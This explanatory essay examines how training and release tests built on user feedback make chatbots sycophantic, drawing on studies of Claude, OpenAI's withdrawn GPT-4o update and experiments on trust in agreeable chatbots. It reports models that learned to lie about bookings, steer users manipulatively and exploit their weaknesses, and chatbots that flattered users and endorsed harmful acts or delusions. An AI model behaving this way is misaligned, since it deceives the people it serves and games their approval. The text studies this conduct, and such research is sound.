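Williams and colleagues first tried mixing examples from two public safety datasets into every round of training. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer relying on them would have underestimated the problem.

Filtering the training data worked better. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to veto harmful conversations, regardless of how the user had reacted. They compared a simple instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that used vetoed replies as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no method was best in every setting.

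In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings. The model instead learned to steer users away from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to detect because a sensible assistant might ask the same thing. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught much of the harmful behaviour, but the model could still learn to be harmful from the borderline replies that passed.

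These experiments can't show how often real users reward harm, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users do so. They call the advice setting unrealistic, and the models they trained were small. The 2% result depends least on these choices, since it requires only that a few people click thumbs-up on bad advice and that the model can identify them.

It also weakens Meta's case for preferring users to annotators. A model normally has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. But a user's messages can reveal their mood, beliefs and weaknesses. Han and colleagues hope that training on users' reactions will adapt models to individual needs, but the same training can teach a model to exploit a user's weaknesses.

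### Thumbs on real conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched real users' conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave users with false beliefs, replace their own value judgments with the AI's, or lead them to act against their values. In some of these conversations, Claude told people that their suspicions of being under surveillance were "CONFIRMED". In others, it called a user's partner toxic or wrote romantic messages that the user apparently sent word for word.

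Of 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025, only about 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In these cases, Claude usually agreed too readily with something the user already believed, and rarely made something up outright.

To find out how users rate such exchanges, Sharma and colleagues analyzed a separate set of 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 classified the interactions, and the researchers compared thumbs-up rates. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of all the interactions. The rate was higher for those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. This held for all three types of harm and was consistent across subject areas.

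The ratings changed when a conversation contained signs that the harm had actually happened. Where users had acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own, the thumbs-up rate was well below the baseline. This is partly because the classifier looked for expressions of regret, among other signs. Where users had come to believe something false, however, the rate was still above the baseline. People who don't know an answer has misled them have no reason to mark it down.

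### Who clicks

The 79.8% figure reflects the share of users who were satisfied only if satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to click. If dissatisfied users were three times as likely to click, the same ratings would imply that 92% of users were satisfied, and if satisfied users were three times as likely, only 57%.

In its summary of the study, Anthropic says that people who leave ratings may not be typical users, and that very good and very bad conversations are probably over-represented. Leaving a rating also sends the company the full conversation, anonymously, which may put people off rating their most private exchanges. Those are often the ones where disempowerment is a risk. The comparison with the baseline is fair only if satisfied and dissatisfied users click in the same proportions in both groups. That may not hold, because someone grateful for emotional support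 may be unusually willing to click.

Timing could account for part of the difference. The overall thumbs-up rate rose from about 74% in late 2024 to about 83% from June 2025, and potentially disempowering exchanges became more common over the same period. These exchanges therefore come disproportionately from months when ratings were higher overall. If all of them dated from June 2025 or later, the right baseline would be about 83%, so timing alone could produce a lead of up to three points.

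The study also can't show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. They may have liked the warmth or practical help in these conversations and put up with the rest. Still, the ratings are evidence against the idea that users reliably notice and penalize this kind of harm.

### Anthropic's test of a preference model

Since developers seldom train on raw thumbs alone, Sharma and colleagues also examined a preference model, Anthropic's term for a reward model. Anthropic had trained this model, which was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that might lead an assistant to give a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 that most often produced one in a trial. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and the researchers used best-of-N selection to see which replies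 the preference model favoured.

The share of disempowering replies hardly changed as N increased. The researchers used two artificial preference models to show that selection could have moved it a long way in either direction. One always chose a disempowering reply if there was one, and the other always avoided them. The real preference model lacked the clear preference for disempowering replies that the thumbs data would suggest, but it sometimes scored one above better replies.

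The prompts were deliberately provocative, so the result doesn't show how the preference model treats everyday conversations. The automated grader that labelled the replies was also inconsistent. It sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference, or to replies with identical advice because one added a phrase like "but you know best". Such random errors could hide a weak preference in either direction. If the result is right, ordinary preference training will leave disempowering replies about as common as before, and developers who want fewer of them will have to include users' long-term interests in the reward, as Sharma and colleagues recommend.

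## A/B tests and the decision to release a model

A company that never trains on its users' reactions may still use them to decide which version of a model to release, usually through an A/B test. Search companies ran these tests for years before chatbots existed, and the mistakes they reported help explain how OpenAI came to release the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025.

### The test step by step

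Suppose a company is considering replacing version A of its assistant with version B. Its software randomly assigns each of 200,000 users to one version and keeps them on it for the whole test. Before the test starts, the team chooses a main metric, which can be one number or a weighted mix of several. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) calls this metric the overall evaluation criterion. In this test, it is the share of users who open the assistant on the seventh day.

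On that day, 40.0% of A's users come back, compared with 40.8% of B's. The difference is 0.8 percentage points, or a 2% lift, since 0.8 is 2% of 40. With 100,000 people in each group, the 95% margin of error is about 0.4 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The team also looks at its guardrail metrics, which might include crashes, waiting times and the share of answers that users report. A simple rule is to release B if its lead exceeds the margin of error and no guardrail has become significantly worse. Under this rule, a harm that no guardrail covers can't stop a release. A rare harm may not stop one either, even if a guardrail covers it. If 10 users in A's group suffer it and 20 in B's, the rate has doubled, but in a test of this size the increase isn't statistically significant.

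Companies often start with fewer users in case the new version is broken. According to Bing, engineers at the Microsoft search engine run a small experiment before showing a change to about 10% of users. They also run A/A tests, in which both groups get the same version. About 5% of these should show a "significant" difference by chance, and a much higher share means something is wrong with the testing system.

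A/B tests are worth the effort because product teams are bad at predicting what will work. Kohavi and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, report that only a third of the ideas tested there improved the metric they were supposed to improve. A company that released whatever its designers believed in would make its product worse fairly often.

### Errors that come to light after a week

A test can only measure what users do before it ends. Suppose users take 30 days on average to discover a seriously wrong answer, for instance because a tax office has to write to them first, and the chance of discovery is the same every day. By the end of a one-week test, they will have discovered about 11% of the seriously wrong answers they received during it, compared with 94% by day 90.

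Suppose version B gives an extra 10 users in every 100 a seriously wrong answer that week, and half of those who find out stop using the product. B loses about 0.5 users per 100 by day 7 and 4.7 by day 90. If its friendlier manner keeps an extra 2 users per 100, B is ahead by 1.5 users per 100 in the one-week test but would be behind by 2.7 in a 90-day test. In the approval model, a longer test raises the share of answers that users have in effect checked, but it still misses errors that they never discover.

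### When worse search results raised revenue

A bug in a Bing experiment once gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Kohavi and colleagues explain that people had to search again to find what they wanted, and that they clicked on advertisements more because the advertisements looked more relevant beside the bad results. Microsoft's executives judged Bing's progress partly by these two measures, and a release rule based on them would have let the bug through.

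The researchers' solution was to split the number of queries into parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a series of searches that ends after 30 minutes without activity. Someone with 10 sessions a month and 2 queries per session makes 20 queries. If bad results raise that to 2.2 queries per session, the total rises to 22. If the same person later gets frustrated and has only 8 sessions a month, the total drops to 17.6. A short test would measure the initial increase but could easily end before the person starts searching less often.

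Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend trying to increase sessions per user, because satisfied users come back more often. Queries per session should generally go down, as long as people are completing their tasks rather than giving up. Revenue also needs a constraint. According to *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter of a textbook on online experiments, Bing's criterion weighs revenue against measures of user experience, including sessions per user.

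### Google's three-month tests

Google had a similar problem with advertising. Showing more ads raises revenue immediately, but users who see many poor ads gradually learn to ignore ads. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how the company's researchers measured this learning.

The researchers kept two groups on different versions, usually for about three months, and then showed both groups the same version. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked on ads had to come from what they had learned during those months. This method gave no result until the end. To get one sooner, the researchers showed version B each day to a new random set of users who normally saw version A, and compared them with users who had been seeing B all along. Both groups saw the same version that day, so the difference between them showed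 how far the long-term users' habits had changed.

Users' willingness to click on ads gradually rose or fell towards a new level, depending on the quality of the ads. Google reduced the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues say that both users and the business benefited. A short test that measured only revenue might well have led Google to keep the ads.

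A company could apply this method to an assistant by keeping one group on a more agreeable version for three months, then giving everyone the same version and seeing whether that group checks answers less. But Hohnhold and colleagues found changes to presentation, which matter most here, much harder to model. Three months is also a long time in this industry. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, or about one every ten weeks.

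### OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update

OpenAI published a short explanation of the failed update in April 2025 and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including new ways of using memory, fresher data and user feedback. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the existing training rewards.

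OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." The company thought the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also saw cases where the memory feature made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

Before release, the new version went through four kinds of review:

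- Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat. The results generally looked good.
- Hands-on testing by experts, which staff call "vibe checks". Some testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.
- Safety evaluations, which could block a release but concentrated on harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide.
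- A small A/B test that looked at thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users seemed to like the new version.

None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although avoiding it was one of OpenAI's published rules for its models and staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company released the model because the metrics were favourable, despite the testers' unease, and now says this "was the wrong call".

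OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What employees told The New York Times

Reporters at The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Their article, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), adds details that OpenAI left out.

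Engineers had made many candidate versions and sent the few that scored best on intelligence and safety into A/B tests. Staff called the winner HH. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The rate of daily or weekly return had by then become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the vibe check. A member said the team found that HH felt off. HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. The team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy, according to three employees, but OpenAI still released HH.

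The two accounts agree on the main events but differ in what they emphasise.

| | OpenAI | The New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Usage in the A/B test | "Usage patterns", with no detail | Users more likely to return daily |
| Testers' warning | Behaviour felt slightly off; some worried about tone and style | The team discussed sycophancy by name |
| Cause | Several changes in combination, probably amplified by thumbs data | Too much weight on exchanges that users liked |
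| Version restored | "More balanced" | GG, from March, which was also sycophantic |

The most important disagreement is over whether specialists warned about sycophancy before release. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag it. If the employees are right, the specialists had already identified the problem, and a dedicated test would mainly have given them a number to compare with the A/B results. OpenAI was already working on such a test, and Anthropic had built one in 2022.

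OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, which suggests that the restored March version, GG, had the problem too. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The withdrawn version, HH, can account for few of these cases at most, because it was available for only a few days. It's also impossible to tell from these cases how many of the people would have had a crisis with a less agreeable chatbot.

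*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, reports that training on user feedback helped make GPT-4o sycophantic and also significantly increased engagement. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI used their choices in training, a method staff called local user preference optimization, or LUPO. According to the article, early versions trained heavily this way showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning, and some employees had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

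### Why the A/B test looked good

The A/B testers liked HH, but many people who posted about it online hated it. When one user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, HH said it "has potential". The test may still have measured average preferences correctly, since people who complain in public aren't a random sample. Someone who receives a compliment in private has little reason to doubt it until they see that hundreds of other people have posted similar ones.

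The serious harms were also too rare for a small test. OpenAI later examined a sample of conversations with its next model, GPT-5, and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a group of 100,000 users would include about 70 who showed these signs. If a new version raised the number by a fifth, to 84, the test would have about a 20% chance of finding a statistically significant increase. For an 80% chance, each group would need over 600,000 users. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run a test that large, but in April 2025 OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

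### The promised changes

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a release. It promised to block releases on the basis of testers' judgment if necessary, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good." It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, try some versions on volunteers first, improve its A/B tests, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

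This would make sycophancy a guardrail and give expert testers something close to a veto, which addresses the April failure fairly directly. OpenAI made a less reassuring promise in its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" instead. Long-term satisfaction should reflect more of the errors users eventually discover, but a user whom the chatbot has persuaded of something false may stay satisfied for years.

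### Colder answers and a growth target

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025. The new model flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media compared the two and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and that they had lost a friend.

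In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

A company can reach such a target by recruiting new users or by getting existing ones to visit more often. If the average weekly user visits on three days, for example, an increase to 3.15 days would be enough. An A/B test can normally help only with the frequency of visits because, as Kohavi and colleagues point out, its design fixes the number of users in each group. Teams that use A/B tests to pursue a target for daily users will therefore tend to select versions that make people visit more often.

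OpenAI also let users choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly". In December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues write that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on one-click feedback and could now benefit from the engagement it produced.

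OpenAI never stopped using user signals. GPT-5 includes a router that decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer. OpenAI trains the router on how often users switch models, which answers they prefer and "measured correctness", according to its announcement, *Introducing GPT-5*. Including correctness is a safeguard if it carries enough weight, but the announcement doesn't give the weights.

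By February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used GPT-4o every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. OpenAI said that when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, it considered feedback from people who missed GPT-4o's warmth. Whether the company met its 5% target isn't public. It missed another goal, a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

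### Do return visits show usefulness?

OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users did what they came to do. It also tracks how regularly users come back, reasoning that people return to ChatGPT because they find it useful.

This argument is reasonable and similar to the one Kohavi and colleagues make for sessions per user. Returning takes the user some effort, and some mistakes will have come to light by then. Return visits are also a better target than time spent, because a good assistant may finish a task quickly.

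According to the Times's sources, HH brought people back more often, but within days OpenAI had decided it wasn't fit for use. The update combined several changes, so some of the extra visits may have come from real improvements, such as better memory. Still, the higher return rate didn't rule out a fault serious enough for OpenAI to withdraw the update.

GPT-5 may be the opposite case, a safer model that connected less well with users. That is Turley's interpretation, though, and a stronger product from Google could also have slowed ChatGPT's growth.

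OpenAI had earlier evidence that frequent use isn't always a good sign. A study it ran with MIT researchers followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is a correlation, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Some employees thought the study was too small and poorly designed. The researchers suggested reminding people to take breaks during very long sessions, but they were unsure how hard to press the product team, and nothing came of the idea for months, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

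Return visits worked well as a measure for Bing because users could see that the results were bad and could switch to another search engine. HH's users could switch too, but many enjoyed its flattery. When a programmer keeps coming back to an assistant whose code runs, that is good evidence that the assistant is useful. It is much weaker evidence when someone returns every evening to hear that their business plan is brilliant, but a single return rate for the whole product counts both kinds of visit equally.

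### What companies said in 2026

The argument over metrics became more public when OpenAI began to sell advertising in ChatGPT. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026), the company wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", and said it put user trust and experience ahead of revenue. The pledge doesn't mention return visits, and CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, offered a cynical translation: "We will optimize for retention, then conversion, then revenue per user."

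Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI when the advertising tests began, made a similar charge in a New York Times essay, reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. She wrote that the company reportedly already optimized for daily active users, probably by making the model more flattering. She relied on press reports for this, so her essay doesn't independently confirm them. She asked for an independent board with binding powers over how the company uses conversations for advertising.

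A March update to OpenAI's *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (2026), the Romanian edition of its page on testing ads, gives "no impact on consumer trust metrics" as one reason to extend the advertising trial to more countries. Used as a guardrail in this way, a trust rating can show whether ads put people off. But OpenAI also promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and users have almost no way to check this. If ads began to affect the answers slightly, trust scores could easily stay the same.

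Anthropic decided against advertising and argued in February that ads would create an incentive to maximise how much time people spend and how often they return. *Claude is a space to think* says these measures "aren't necessarily aligned with being genuinely helpful", since the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic was also promoting its product against a rival's, and it doesn't say in the post which measures it uses to decide on its own releases.

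Elon Musk promoted a measure at xAI called "user active seconds", which tracks how long people talk to its chatbot Grok, according to two people cited by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. xAI instructed one of its AI companions to create a connection that left users "wanting more right now". The company didn't respond to the reporters' questions. Meta, by contrast, has published the engagement results of its live tests of AI characters.

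### What outsiders cannot check

OpenAI hasn't said how many people tried HH, for how long, or how large its lead was, so outsiders can't tell whether the testers' objections were weighed against a lead of 0.5% or 5%, or whether that lead was already shrinking when the test ended. OpenAI withdrew HH quickly, which was right for users but left no long-term data on how people would have responded.

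Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by former technology officials from American regulators and the Justice Department, lists other unanswered questions: who approved the release, what score a model needed, how HH compared with earlier versions, and what testing showed that the fixes had worked. As of July 2025, OpenAI had published only general descriptions of those fixes and hadn't arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

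The same problem affects the company's later assurances. OpenAI says it has changed how it uses feedback, but outsiders don't know how much weight it now gives thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or whether a poor sycophancy score has ever stopped the release of a version that users preferred. "Consumer trust metrics" could mean a survey question, the rate of cancelled subscriptions or something else. People can test a released model for sycophancy, but they can't see the rejected candidates, which would show what the company was willing to give up to get more users to come back.

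## Why agreeable chatbots score higher on trust

Several experiments isolate how much users like agreement itself, which the A/B test of OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update can't show. They give some people a chatbot that takes their side and others one that doesn't. Most concern personal advice, where users can rarely look up the right answer.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The prompts were 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, 6,560 statements about possibly harmful acts (such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work), and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Readers had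 blamed the poster in all 2,000 cases.

On average, the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. They sided with 51% of the Reddit posters and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. On the ordinary requests, their rate was 48% above the human rate of 39%. The 49% and 48% are probably percentage points, because 49 is the rounded average of 51, 47 and 48, and a relative increase can't be calculated from the Reddit voters' 0%.

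The rates exclude the majority of replies, which took no clear side. For a typical model, the figure for harmful acts is based on 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so outright endorsements made up only about a tenth of its replies. The models, which included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, are also no longer current.

### Three experiments on trust

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two, people imagined themselves as the person Reddit users had blamed in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized that person's behaviour. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat with a model whose replies either took their side or expressed disapproval. The agreeable model endorsed users about as often as commercial products do.

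The trust scores come from the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust and cover performance trust (in the system's ability) and moral trust (in its integrity). The table gives the estimated effect of agreement in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
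| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Agreement raised rated quality by 9 to 15%, performance trust by 6 to 8%, moral trust by 6 to 9% and intention to return by 13%. It also made people 25 to 62% more convinced that they were right and 10 to 28% less willing to repair the conflict. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

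The effects on trust are modest. Judging from the confidence intervals for the live chats, a random person from the agreeable group would give a higher trust score than a random person from the other group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. This estimate assumes groups of equal size and roughly bell-shaped scores. For people's belief that they were right, the figure is about 67%, so the conversation changed their view of their own conduct more than their view of the chatbot. The effect on trust is hard to notice in any one user, but an A/B test with thousands of users would detect it easily.

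Agreement raised trust in the imagined conflicts by at least as much as in the live chats, even though Reddit's voters had blamed the user in every imagined conflict. If the scores had tracked good judgment, at least as the voters saw it, agreement should have lowered them there. Higher trust in the agreeable model isn't necessarily a mistake, though, because some people in the live chats were surely in the right, and the agreeable model gave them the better verdict.

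### Tone, labels and apparent objectivity

The experiment that varied tone used warm, informal replies and neutral, machine-like ones. Tone did not significantly affect how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and agreement had a similar effect on each in both styles. Making a sycophantic chatbot sound colder would therefore probably not protect its users' judgment.

Tone did affect one of the trust scores: agreement raised moral trust less when the wording was warm. If the regression used the neutral style as its baseline, agreement added about 0.6 points in that style and almost nothing in the warm style. The confidence interval for this difference nearly reaches zero, so it may be due to chance. Still, people might plausibly discount support from a gushing chatbot and believe the same verdict from one that sounds detached.

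Participants often described the agreeable models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". According to Stanford University (2026), where Cheng works, users couldn't tell when a model was being overly agreeable, perhaps because the models seldom said outright that the user was right. One prompt came from someone who had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a wish to understand the relationship beyond money.

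People who considered the adviser more objective were also more strongly affected by its agreement. Cheng and colleagues measured this perception but didn't vary it, so the causation may run the other way, since someone who has just accepted a flattering verdict has a reason to call its source objective.

In the remaining experiment, an AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. That label raised moral trust by 1.09 points, more than agreement did, and also raised performance trust, rated quality and intention to return. It had no significant effect on how much the replies swayed participants' judgments of the conflict, so a low trust score doesn't mean that users are safe from bad advice.

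### Training a model to be warm

Cheng and colleagues changed the tone of a reply without changing its verdict, but training a model to be warmer can change the verdict too. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations more warmly while preserving their meaning, then trained five models on the results. They tested the models on questions with checkable answers about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

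The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training added 7.4 percentage points on average when the question came without any personal remarks. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and it was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down says the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average for plain questions.)

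Training itself doesn't seem to have caused the errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but a 7-point gap in error rates remained after adjusting for length. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and the smallest did worse only on general knowledge. A team that ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem.

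Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, so a model that learns to write like a kind person may also learn to avoid contradicting people. Telling a model to be warm, without training it, had smaller and less consistent effects. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test whether users trusted the warm models more, but in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, a warm tone alone had no significant effect on trust or intention to return. A company could therefore lose accuracy by training its model to be warm and gain little trust. But some users do value warmth, as the complaints about GPT-5's coldness showed.

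### Default chatbots

In a study published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, Hall and Hart (2026) asked each of 438 participants to choose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discuss it with a validating chatbot, a challenging one, or a widely used model with its default behaviour. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean blog article about the study, reports that people who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more willing to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth.

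The default chatbot had about the same effects as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and thinking. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that ordinary products often side with the user, and it suggests that a company may already be getting much of the benefit of agreement without intending to. The evidence is limited to one conversation on one subject. People can also feel they have learned something when they haven't, and Hall and Hart didn't measure whether anyone made a better decision. Longer replies may reflect deeper thought, but people also write more when they have to defend themselves.

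Hall and Hart ask in their article's title whether AI encourages lax thinking or whether people's preference for validation makes it that way, and they lean towards the second answer. Their experiment supports the claim that people like validation, but the claim that this preference shapes the models depends on evidence about training, such as Sharma and colleagues' analysis of Anthropic's preference data.

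### Agreement compared with neutrality

Cheng and colleagues compared agreement only with disapproval, so part of the difference in trust may come from irritation at being criticized. A neutral reply would have helped separate that irritation from the effect of agreement, but the researchers found that people often read neutral replies as quiet approval.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. The underlying model, GPT-4o, tended to agree with users even when not instructed to, so the researchers used a second language model call to remove the validating phrases from each reply.

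In one of their experiments, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the agreeable or the neutral chatbot. The agreeable one scored 0.73 standard deviations higher on esteem support (validation and recognition of the user's strengths), 0.54 higher on emotional support, and 0.39 higher on giving people confidence about what to do next. The two were about equal on practical advice and new perspectives. Agreement therefore raises ratings even when the alternative doesn't criticize anyone. However, these weren't ratings of trust, and people didn't think the agreeable chatbot was more informative.

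The harm to judgment is less clear when the agreeable chatbot is compared with a neutral one. In a separate experiment on conflicts, with 1,099 participants, a single conversation with the agreeable chatbot didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than a conversation with the neutral one did. Some of the harm that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from criticism prompting people to apologize, rather than from agreement making them less willing to. The two papers measured different outcomes, though, so they don't directly contradict each other. A user who is in the wrong still loses something by not being told, whether the chatbot agrees or stays neutral.

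### Three weeks of conversations

Most of these experiments involved one conversation, so they provide little evidence about people who use a chatbot for months. Agreement might become less appealing once users notice that the chatbot approves of everything.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested this over three weeks with 1,364 Americans. They assigned people to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations on subjects such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, which the researchers chose because uncritical support could do harm. About 84% of them completed every session.

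Throughout the three-week study, people with the agreeable chatbot found the conversations more helpful than the other groups did, felt better after them and were more inclined to act on the advice. They also felt more understood, and this feeling grew over time even though the chatbot didn't remember earlier conversations. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale, a small effect of 0.19 standard deviations.

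Some side effects were also small, and others didn't appear. People with the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but they spent about as much time with others. They were no more certain of their views than the neutral group, though more certain than people with the challenging chatbot. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments on political conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind over three weeks of personal advice when people compared themselves with the average person.

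Bad advice can also take much longer than three weeks to show its effects. Lee cites a South Korean government survey in which 17.8% of the 449 people who had used AI for mental health or counselling said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner.

### The comment in *Science*

In July 2026 *Science* published *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a comment by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University on Cheng and colleagues' article. Meng accepts that the experiments establish a causal link and calls sycophancy a predictable by-product of training on users' preferences, but he questions the human baseline. In a passage quoted in Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), he writes that people flatter each other too, and that highly rated online comments may not resemble real social life. Friends might well have sided with the user more often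 than Reddit's voters did.

Cheng and colleagues reply in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right baseline depends on the role a chatbot plays, and that people use the same system as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose strangers with no stake in the conflict as their baseline because many users expect an outside opinion. A second baseline of crowdworkers' judgments gave similar results. They say it is an open question whether people close to the user would differ more or less from the models.

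Meng's objection affects the claim that chatbots agree 49% more often than people, but it has little bearing on the trust experiments, which compare one chatbot's replies with another's.

Meng also warns that reducing sycophancy could make chatbots seem less empathetic and less usable, which would discourage people from adopting them. Reducing it may be fairly easy technically. Lee reports that in 1,280 simulated conversations with users who held delusional beliefs, telling eight models not to reinforce a belief just to please the user cut replies that affirmed the delusion by 73.8%. The study involved no real users, so it can't show how the instruction would affect ratings. Hall and Hart's results suggest that ratings would fall if a chatbot went as far as challenging people.

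### Users who prefer candour

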